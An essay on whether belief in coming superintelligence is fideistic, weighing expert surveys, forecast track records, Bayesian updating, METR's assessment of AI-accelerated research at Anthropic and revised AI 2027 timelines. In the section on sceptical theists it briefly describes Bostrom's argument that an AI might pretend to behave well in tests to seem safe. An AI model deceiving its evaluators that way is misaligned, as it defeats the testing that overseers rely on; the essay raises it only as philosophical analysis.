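The reasoning is a valid process of elimination. If a key must be in one of three rooms and is not in two of them, it is in the third. The conclusion is about the believers, not the machines. The authors have friends who hold religious doctrines without a rationalist or empiricist basis, and don't infer from this that the doctrines are false. They do think that fideism, while perhaps acceptable in religion, has no place in science.

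In a footnote, they charge Alan Turing with the same "fatal sin" because he predicted in 1950 that computers would converse about as well as people by 2000. They add that one of them had "happily conceded" in 1992 that machines would pass Turing's test, though he gave no date. Leaving out the date makes the prediction safer but doesn't prove it. Unless he had a proof, he violated the strong rationalism that he and his co-authors profess.

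Premises 2 and 3 also concern only the argument that Good proposed and Chalmers rebuilt. Someone who has never heard of it and relies on METR's measurements may have a better or worse basis for her belief. By the paper's own definition, a belief is fideistic only if *every* argument for it contains a weak premise, so refuting the most popular argument does not show that the belief is fideistic.

### Whether there is a fourth possibility

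Premise 1 is doubtful too. Most people who expect next year's eclipse rely on induction from earlier predictions, which fits none of the three definitions as it stands. Inference to the best explanation doesn't fit them either. Suppose a woman finds wet footprints in the hall and the biscuit tin open, and concludes that her son is back from swimming. She hasn't seen him, and she can't deduce that he is home, since a burglar might also have wet feet. She believes it because her son's return explains what she found better than a burglary does.

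People often extend such inferences to the future. A doctor decides that measles best explains a child's fever and spots, then predicts that the rash will spread. METR's staff reasoned similarly when they concluded that AI's help with research probably explained much of the faster progress at Anthropic. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out the main danger: the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be a poor one.

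Bringsjord and colleagues could answer that adding one more premise makes such reasoning deductive, as it did with the eclipse. Here the premise might be "the best explanation of these spots is the true one". This defence is better than it looks, because by their definitions a belief satisfies weak rationalism if some valid argument for it has no premise below "probable", and is fideistic if every argument for it has at least one premise below "probable". If both definitions cover the same arguments, every belief meets exactly one of them, so there is no fourth possibility.

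However, this defence makes both the empiricist standard and the elimination unnecessary. "P, therefore P" is a formally valid argument. It will never persuade anybody, but if P is probable on a believer's evidence, the argument has a probable premise and she is not a fideist. To tell whether she is one, we have to find out whether her evidence makes the forecast probable, which is what we wanted to know in the first place. The authors had little evidence on that question except the slow progress of computer programming by machines, and they admitted that this was weak.

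### Taking an expert's word for it

Testimony matters more than either of the other omissions, because most people who expect superintelligence heard about it from somebody and have never studied a growth model. Hume thought we trust witnesses because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought we are entitled to trust people from the start, as children do, until we have a reason for doubt. They might disagree about whether to trust a stranger's directions, but hardly about AI forecasts, because experts contradict one another, which is already a reason for doubt.

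Forecasters also differ from witnesses, because an expert who predicts superintelligence can offer only a judgement, while someone who reports a robbery saw it happen. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed what a layperson can check without becoming an expert herself: how well the experts answer objections, how many others agree with them, what qualified judges think of them, what interests they have and how often they have been right.

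Before any of that, she should check what the experts were asked. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, together with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

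- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039 and a three in four chance by 2065.

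A newspaper reader could easily come away thinking that experts consider AGI more likely than not by 2050. But the 2050 figure applies only if the panel does agree before 2100, so the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. It is about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, and it passes one half in the late 2050s. (These figures are rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

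The panel was asked about AGI, not superintelligence, and a machine could beat nine professionals in ten without surpassing the best. But a superintelligence that was cheap enough would count as AGI, so anyone who relies on this panel alone should put superintelligence by 2030 well below 20 per cent. The panelists were also asked when they will *agree* that AGI exists, which may be years after it does. A footnote to the same results defines AGI differently, as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and mentions no limit on cost.

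Such details have already misled people. In 2025 the institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress up to 2030. It reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who is sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" expects most of the panel to choose something else. After readers complained, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

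The wording of a survey question can move the answer by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median result of a 2023 survey of AI researchers was an even chance by 2047 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could fully automate every *occupation*, the median year in the same survey was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is inconsistent to put the occupations later. The review also warns that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be over-represented in such surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the next survey in the series, from 2024, has the words "sooner than we thought" in its title.

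*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a view about policy and doesn't give a layperson a date for any future event. A researcher might want a pause because she thinks there is a one in twenty chance of catastrophe.

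### When the experts disagree

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts said about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter said about 30 per cent or less. A layperson with no reason to prefer either group could have chosen a figure midway between, about 55 per cent.

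She now has a reason, because Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The optimists had given this event a probability of 0.81, and the doubters had given it 0.30. If she trusted the two groups equally before, she should now trust the optimists 2.7 times as much as the doubters on questions like this one. A single result doesn't justify a larger shift, and a question about mathematics may be a poor guide to one about superintelligence.

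Longer records are of limited help. In a 2022 tournament, domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, so knowledge of a subject gave no visible advantage. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level machines by 2030. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate. This counts in their favour, but someone who correctly predicts next year's test scores can still be wrong about 2030.

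Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their opinions independently. Suppose a layperson thinks an expert is twice as likely to predict AGI by 2040 if it is coming by then as if it isn't. One prediction then doubles the layperson's odds of AGI by 2040, and ten independent predictions multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of the ten experts are repeating the first, all ten only double the odds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of the 111 expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. They are experts on security, and many presumably got their dates from the AI industry, so their agreement adds little evidence to the industry's own predictions.

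People in the AI industry know more about it than outsiders do, but they also have more money at stake. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, some of whom had seen unreleased systems, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Talk of powerful AI can raise the value of their shares, but asking for the means to slow down could lower it, which makes their warning more credible. *Pacing the Frontier* warned of "a real risk" that progress would outrun human understanding and control, and called the size of the acceleration hard to predict. A reader who concludes from it that superintelligence is certain is claiming more than the signatories did.

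It is also unclear who the experts are. Of the 277 experts who answered the question about mathematics, 63 were computer scientists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). This mix is defensible if, as Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable*, the dispute is mainly about how technology develops over long periods, which engineers are not specially trained to judge. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini probably underrate technical evidence, since a doubled pace of research is relevant to anyone's forecast. But an economic historian's forecast for dates decades away may deserve as much attention as a programmer's.

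A layperson may therefore rely on experts when they have answered the question she is asking and she has some reason to think their judgement is better than a guess. Where they disagree, her belief should reflect the spread of their opinions, and she should favour one side only if she has a reason to, such as its track record. A layperson who says "perhaps one chance in five by 2039, going by the panel" has done this. It would be absurd to call her a fideist, even though she has no proof and has not perceived the event.

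### Mistaken believers

In 2011, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* raised a different objection to an early abstract of the argument. Even if believers in the Singularity have no evidence, the commenter wrote, they aren't necessarily fideists, because fideists think they neither have nor need evidence. Most of these believers think they need evidence and have it, so "the worst they can be is wrong".

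The wording of the 2012 definition supports the commenter. It defines fideism as the view that one *ought* to believe with little or no evidence, and a woman who overrates her evidence does not hold that view. The paper's title describes the belief as fideistic, but its conclusion describes the believers as fideists. Someone can hold a belief that goes beyond the evidence without approving of believing that way.

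The best answer the authors could give is that people's actions show their real standards. A man who says he never gambles but buys a lottery ticket every week is a gambler. The authors count even "timid" fideism, which relies on a counterbalanced premise, as wishful thinking, whether or not the believers would admit to it. Clifford's shipowner was sincere too, and "at worst mistaken" seems too kind a description of him.

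That answer works for the shipowner because Clifford tells us that he stifled his doubts. Bringsjord and colleagues have no such story about believers in the Singularity. A counterbalanced premise shows that a believer has overrated something, but people overrate evidence through haste or bad arithmetic as well as through hope. To find out which it was, one can point out the mistake and see what happens. The accountant corrects his figures. Someone whose confidence never moves while one argument after another collapses was probably not relying on the arguments. (This sign needs some care, because a woman with five independent arguments can lose one and reasonably stay almost as confident.)

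The charge of fideism fits Turing better than it fits most recent believers. He wrote in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, and he stated them anyway because he thought conjectures could suggest useful research. But he offered his prediction as a conjecture, which needs less support than a firm belief.

### The comparison with religion

Critics often support the charge of fideism by pointing out how much the forecast resembles religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared popular books on robotics and AI with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found dissatisfaction with the present world and the expectation of a perfect one, where people will live in new bodies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil invites such comparisons. Fisher and Severini recount that he answered "Not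 yet" when a documentary-maker asked him whether God exists, and that he has called the Singularity our "destiny".

In a 2012 chapter, "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined one of these hopes, that people will live on as software. She questioned whether a copy of a dead person's mind would be that person. The cyberneticist Heylighen agreed in a reply that it would not, but thought she had neglected the main reason. He argued that he is the same man he was forty years ago because his body and personality have continued without a break, and that a program a machine builds decades after his death would have no such continuity. He conceded that someone might survive if engineers gradually replaced the parts of their body.

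This dispute is about personal identity. A person can expect superintelligence by 2040 without expecting to be brought back after death. The hope of immortality is relevant only as a motive. Someone who thinks he will live forever if superintelligence arrives before he dies has a strong reason to want an early date, so he should check his evidence for one with particular care.

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan compares people who want to speed up AI with the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who hoped to become godlike by throwing off moral restraint. Moynihan also finds forerunners of the more cautious side in late medieval theologians, who worried about what an all-powerful God *could* do, as distinct from what he had chosen to do. Moynihan likens this to the distinction between a superintelligence that shares human interests and one that doesn't.

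He doesn't conclude that the danger is imaginary. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is illegitimate because it is only the Christian expectation of the end times in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied that people came to believe in progress partly because the end times kept failing to arrive. Progress replaced that expectation, and people then stretched the idea to answer questions that religion had taught them to ask, such as what history is for. If Blumenberg is right, the religious background is a reason to look for exaggeration, especially in claims that AI will give history its purpose or settle every disagreement, but it does not discredit a measurement of how fast AI systems are improving.

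Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later accepted a version of it because of what they observed. The novelist Charles Stross traced the idea of the Singularity back to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker. A commenter under *[LINK] Charlie Stross* pointed out the fallacy by jokingly asking whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one.

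The origin of a belief matters when the belief is used as evidence. If people raised in a Christian culture tend to expect a sudden transformation of the world whatever the facts are, then the number of them who expect one from AI is weak evidence that it is coming, and a layperson should discount their testimony. Forecasters without any religious motive can also go badly wrong. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

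In *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher compared Nick Bostrom's reasoning about AI risk with that of sceptical theists. Some people object that a good God would not permit pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to tell whether suffering is pointless. Bostrom argued that good behaviour in tests would not show an AI to be safe, because the AI might be pretending. Each argument gives a reason not to count apparent evidence against a belief, whether the belief is that God exists or that AI is dangerous.

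Danaher thought this might be either a reason to reject Bostrom's position or a further reason to worry about AI. The parallel is limited because researchers can examine a machine's inner workings and set traps for it, and nobody can do that with God. But a believer could still make the mistake of treating either reply as evidence, when it only answers an objection. If someone's only reason to expect a hostile superintelligence is that good behaviour doesn't rule one out, they have no evidence for it and believe in it as a fideist would.

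### Someone certain that it will never come

The same tests apply to a woman who is certain that nobody will ever build a superintelligence. Under strong rationalism, she must prove this from premises that are certain, and the best-known attempts, the arguments from Gödel's theorem, persuade few specialists. Her belief also fails strict empiricism, since nobody can observe the whole future. By elimination, she is a fideist. By this argument, believers and deniers are both fideists, and only people who suspend judgement are not.

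Bringsjord and colleagues were more careful than she is. They thought it "highly unlikely" that people would create human-level AI, but did not say it was impossible. Still, they based this judgment on a long record of failure, which is ordinary induction and fits neither of the standards they said should apply in science.

Physicists are right to be sure that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine, because a thoroughly tested law forbids it. No known law forbids machines from surpassing people, so saying they never will is a very strong claim. If civilisation lasts another thousand years, someone who is 99 per cent sure that superintelligence won't arrive in that time must put the average annual chance at about 1 in 100,000. Someone who only doubts that it will arrive by 2030 needs far less confidence.

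Believers also make accusations about motive. In his reply to the 2012 chapter, Michael Anissimov suspected that people who deny machines can match humans start from a feeling that humans are special and look for arguments afterwards. He may be right about some of them, but if he means this to show that they are wrong, it is the genetic fallacy again.

### Five questions for four people

These questions help to separate fideists from people who are only mistaken:

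1. What exactly does the person believe, by what date, and how confidently?
2. What support can they name, including the people whose word they are taking?
3. Would they have the same support if the belief were false?
4. What did they do the last time some of that support failed?
5. If they admit that the evidence falls short, do they think they may believe anyway?

Tomas, a bus driver, is sure that superintelligence will arrive next year. He read the headline of Croxton's article, which says that experts think it "may arrive as soon as next year", and missed the "may". An editor could have run that headline whether or not superintelligence was coming, so Tomas does badly on the third question. But when his daughter shows him the panel's figures, he says he had no idea and stops being sure, which suggests that he was mistaken but not a fideist.

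Victor, an investor, says that he follows the evidence. He was 95 per cent sure of superintelligence by 2023 because of faster chips, then 95 per cent sure of it by 2025 because of chatbots. Now he is 95 per cent sure of it by 2028 because AI is speeding up research. If his first two figures had been right and the errors unrelated, the chance of his being wrong both times would have been one in 400. His confidence has stayed the same while his arguments have changed, so the answer to the fourth question shows that he is in practice a fideist. His latest argument may still be a good one, and somebody else could hold it for better reasons.

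Irene, a retired teacher with Parkinson's disease, believes that superintelligence will arrive by 2035 and cure her. She has read a lot about it and thinks the evidence is evenly balanced. She says she would rather live in hope, and she still takes her tablets. She answers yes to the fifth question, which makes her a timid fideist, and a more candid one than Victor.

Helen, a lawyer, is certain that no machine will ever be more intelligent than a person. In 2023 her reason was that a machine could never prove an important new theorem. After a machine settled the Riemann hypothesis, she decided that proving theorems had never required real intelligence. Vinge complained about this habit in his comment on the 2012 chapter, writing that the milestones machines had passed were trivial only to people who called them so afterwards. If Helen would say the same of a machine that surpassed everyone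 at everything, she is only refusing to use the word "intelligent", not denying the forecast. If she does mean to deny it, she has treated her evidence as Victor treated his. She could instead have said that she doubts it will happen by 2030 and defended that with the panel's figures.

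## Checking earlier judgements against what has happened

When a machine settled the Riemann hypothesis, Helen stayed certain of her belief and found a new reason for it. How much she should have changed her mind, if at all, depends on the standard she holds.

A rationalist goes back to the argument, finds the premise that the news bears on, and grades it again. The grades are coarse, so news can change his verdict suddenly or not at all. If the news raises the weakest premise from counterbalanced to probable, a weak rationalist may now believe the conclusion. If that premise was already probable, more supporting news doesn't change what he may believe. A strong rationalist can ignore nearly all news about AI, because no test result makes a claim about unbuilt machines certain. A strict empiricist can also ignore it until the predicted event happens.

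An inductive empiricist changes her confidence by an amount that depends on the new evidence. A fideist's belief need not change, since it never depended on the evidence. But on Bishop's moderate version of fideism, a person may believe only while the evidence leaves the question open, so enough evidence against the belief would make it impermissible.

### How far to move

Bayes's theorem gives the size of the inductive empiricist's change. Stated in odds, it is:

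new odds = old odds × (probability of the news if the claim is true ÷ probability of the news if it is false)

Nadia, an accountant, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI systems will do all AI research without human help by the end of 2028, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that AI has already made research at a leading company much faster. She estimates that her chance of hearing such news by now was 60 per cent if the claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The news is three times as likely if the claim is true, so her odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

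Her confidence has more than doubled, but she still thinks the claim is more likely false than true. If the news had not come, she would have had to lower her confidence to about 11 per cent. The chance of hearing nothing was 40 per cent if the claim is true and 80 per cent if it is false, so hearing nothing would have halved her odds.

A forecaster can easily count the same news twice. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and the same day Scripps News ran an Associated Press story reporting the main finding, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If Nadia triples her odds for the assessment and triples them again for the story, she reaches 69 per cent, but she makes the same mistake as someone who counts experts separately when they only repeat one another.

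### The toddler and the novice programmer

The observations made in 2012 also need to be checked against what has happened since. Bringsjord and colleagues asked what anyone perceives that gives a reason to expect human-level machine intelligence, and answered "Nothing". They wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to communicate in ordinary language. They also wrote that no machine could turn a standard mathematical specification of a function on the natural numbers into a program that computes it, even when the function was simple enough for an introductory class.

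The remark about toddlers is out of date. Language models now converse fluently about almost anything. According to a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), they learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, without a dictionary or any built-in link between words and meanings. In the process they develop a way of representing meaning that researchers took some time to understand. Toddlers still learn from far fewer words, but the 2012 complaint was about how well machines communicate, not how efficiently they learn.

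The programming test is too broad to apply as written. Taken literally, it covers every function on the natural numbers, including functions that no program computes. It also covers some computable functions that nobody yet knows how to program. For example, let *f*(*n*) be 1 for every *n* if some unsolved conjecture is true, and 0 for every *n* if it is false. A one-line program computes *f*, but nobody can say which program without settling the conjecture. A fairer test would give machines and beginners the same beginners' exercises. Vinge, commenting on the chapter by Bringsjord and colleagues, thought that the computers of 2012 could already compete with people at such exercises.

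Current systems are far past that level. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Tom's Hardware, and in May 2026 it succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but this figure is less useful. The company says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

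Mathematics has changed even faster. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. That month AI also solved its first Millennium Prize Problem, and two months later it solved the Riemann hypothesis.

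Bringsjord and colleagues used the two failures to argue that premise 1 of Chalmers's argument, that there will be human-level AI, was neither evident nor probable. Machines no longer fail in either way. If some barrier had kept them below people at language or programming, the failures should have continued, so the successes are evidence for the premise and also remove an objection to it. On a timescale of centuries, premise 1 now looks closer to beyond reasonable doubt than to merely probable.

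Super-Turing minds are still possible, because the claim that they could exist was never about particular tasks. But they are needed to explain fewer abilities, since a mind does not need super-Turing powers to hold a conversation, write programs or prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Premises 2 and 3 concern what happens after AI reaches human level, and the new observations are mostly irrelevant to them. The coding results support premise 2 slightly, because AI systems are programs. But a machine could write excellent code on request and still have no good ideas about how to build a better machine.

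### Five dated predictions

Bringsjord and colleagues listed several dates that forecasters had given, including Turing's date for conversation and four for superintelligence. In December 2026 they stand as follows:

| Forecaster | Prediction as the 2012 chapter gives it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Machines match people in language by 2000 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Superintelligence by 2000 | Missed |
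| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence explosion between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Superintelligence by 2021 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2000 | Superintelligence by 2030 | Open |

Turing's prediction was milder than the table suggests. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of typed questions. Machines could not meet that standard in 2000, but those of the 2020s can. He was right about what would happen but expected it roughly two decades too soon.

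Good had said only that his machine was more probable than not. The Brier score, a common way to mark such forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Good meant 60 per cent, his score is 0.6², or 0.36. Someone who had said 50 per cent would score 0.25, and someone who had said 10 per cent would score 0.01. Good therefore did badly, but better than someone who had been sure of the machine, who would score 1.

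Yudkowsky now lists his 1996 essay as "obsolete" on his website. Vinge's range has four years left. His other forecast, that people would have the *means* to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, reached its deadline in 2023. It is hard to judge because people might have had the means without knowing it. Kurzweil's deadline may be later than the one in the table, since he put the Singularity at 2045 in a 2005 book.

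Three of the forecast dates have passed, and all three were too early. This is weaker evidence of over-optimism than it looks, because until an event happens, we can only learn that a forecast of its date was too early. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, Yudkowsky's forecast of 2021 will have been nine years too early and a forecast of 2200 will have been 170 years too late, but today we can see only Yudkowsky's error. To find out whether forecasters lean early or late, we need to check predictions of events that have since happened.

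### Eighteen months of recent forecasts

Todd collected predictions of AI progress in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated its speed, and not by much. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
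|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Most forecasters: under 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Typical forecasts: under 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
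| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row answered in December 2024, so they expected to wait about thirty years for something that took less than two. Todd did little better on that question. He had given the event a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of about 0.86.

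He traced his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace did last. He had also read test scores on the wrong scale. When a test is new, doubling a score from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as doubling it from 10 to 20, so a model at 4 per cent may be much closer to 20 than it seems.

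These results should not count as six independent failures, because most of them may come from a single mistake about whether the faster pace would last. The table also omits that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Another record of forecasts seems to contradict Todd. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 12 of the most publicised predictions about AI. Five had come due by mid-August, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But highly publicised predictions tend to be extreme, and the ledger counts a near miss the same as a wild one. It marks as wrong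 the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. At Anthropic, the share passed 80 per cent in 2026. Anthropic is only one company, and an unusual one, but his prediction seems to have been off by months rather than decades.

A layperson who relied on superforecasters or on surveys of researchers should therefore move her own dates somewhat earlier. She should make a smaller correction to the panel's AGI forecasts, because the panelists made them in spring 2026, after seeing some of these surprises. Most of the surprises also came from tests with checkable answers, where one would expect AI to improve fastest.

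### What METR found at Anthropic

Premises 2 and 3 depend on whether AI systems can help to make better ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR investigated this at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there without payment from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data.

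Their main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

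The headline judgement that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled also drew on the evidence the company redacted. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous, and that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

AI's contribution to the acceleration is even harder to measure. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff felt about 12 times faster at their own work, but Brinsa points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can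 all fail.

This is good evidence for premise 2. Bot Mutiny reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". If systems with that limitation already speed up the work so much, systems as good as the researchers should be able to carry it past human level. Premise 2 still seems at least probable, and a sceptic now has to explain why AI systems would stop speeding up the work just as they improve.

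There is less evidence for premise 3. It holds only if gains continue through many generations of machines, and we would see one year of faster progress whether the gains were going to continue or run out in 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration. But he adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part that matters most for premise 3.

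Nadia might now reconsider her factor of three. If she puts much weight on the 1.4 and the possible slow stretch, she may decide that the news is only 1.5 times as likely if her claim is true as if it is false. Her probability should then be 27 per cent, not 43. Bayes's theorem requires a figure for this ratio, which she has to estimate herself.

Outsiders also got the news late. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a doubling and called more than a doubling plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

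### The AI 2027 authors change their dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Todd reports that events have since moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he checked. By August 2026 the group had moved its own dates later, and Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers could be the best in the world.

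On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's assessment. All of them now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Such an AI would come close to Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

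They took the assessment to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (Eighty per cent of a doubling, on a scale where speed-ups multiply, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) In August, even their most aggressive set of simulations had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. So they discarded every simulated future that did not match the new figure. In the rest, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027.

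This is Bayesian updating by brute force, and it is sound if the model is sound. But the model gave this outcome a chance of less than 4 per cent, which is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a reader was 80 per cent confident in it and gave the other 20 per cent to a rival model, which gave the same outcome a 40 per cent chance. The odds of the first model against the rival are now 0.8 × 0.04 to 0.2 × 0.4, or 2 to 5, so she should take her dates mainly from the rival. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one of which gave the middle of 2028.

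Other people changed their minds by very different amounts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so he had much to revise after the assessment. Mowshowitz barely changed his view because he had expected something like it. This can be rational. If a person was already 90 per cent sure that some news was coming, its arrival can raise her confidence in a belief from 50 per cent to at most about 56 per cent, since 0.5 ÷ 0.9 is about 0.56.

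Greenblatt had also revised in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly strong reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough for models to handle eight-hour tasks by that August, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than in earlier years. Victor, the investor whose confidence stayed at 95 per cent through two failed forecasts, has never made such a revision.

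### Being right and having been justified

Tomas, the bus driver, was sure that superintelligence would arrive next year because he had missed the word "may" in a headline. Suppose his daughter had never corrected him, and superintelligence does arrive next year. He will have been right by luck, because he would have misread the headline in the same way if superintelligence had been a century off.

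It is harder to tell whether a forecast was well grounded when we don't know the forecaster's reasons. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the recent progress in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but to decide which of them had better grounds, we would have to know what reasons each could have given in July 2025, which excludes the proofs of 2026.

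Later events cannot settle the charge of fideism either. Bringsjord and colleagues said that their conclusion would hold "regardless of what the future holds", and they were right about that. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, that will not show that anyone who expected it in 2012 had good reasons at the time. Bringsjord and colleagues also thought human-level AI "highly unlikely" because machines had failed for so long. Progress since then does not show that this view was unreasonable in 2012, but the argument was weak even then, because a long record of failure is weak evidence about a field whose methods are about to change.

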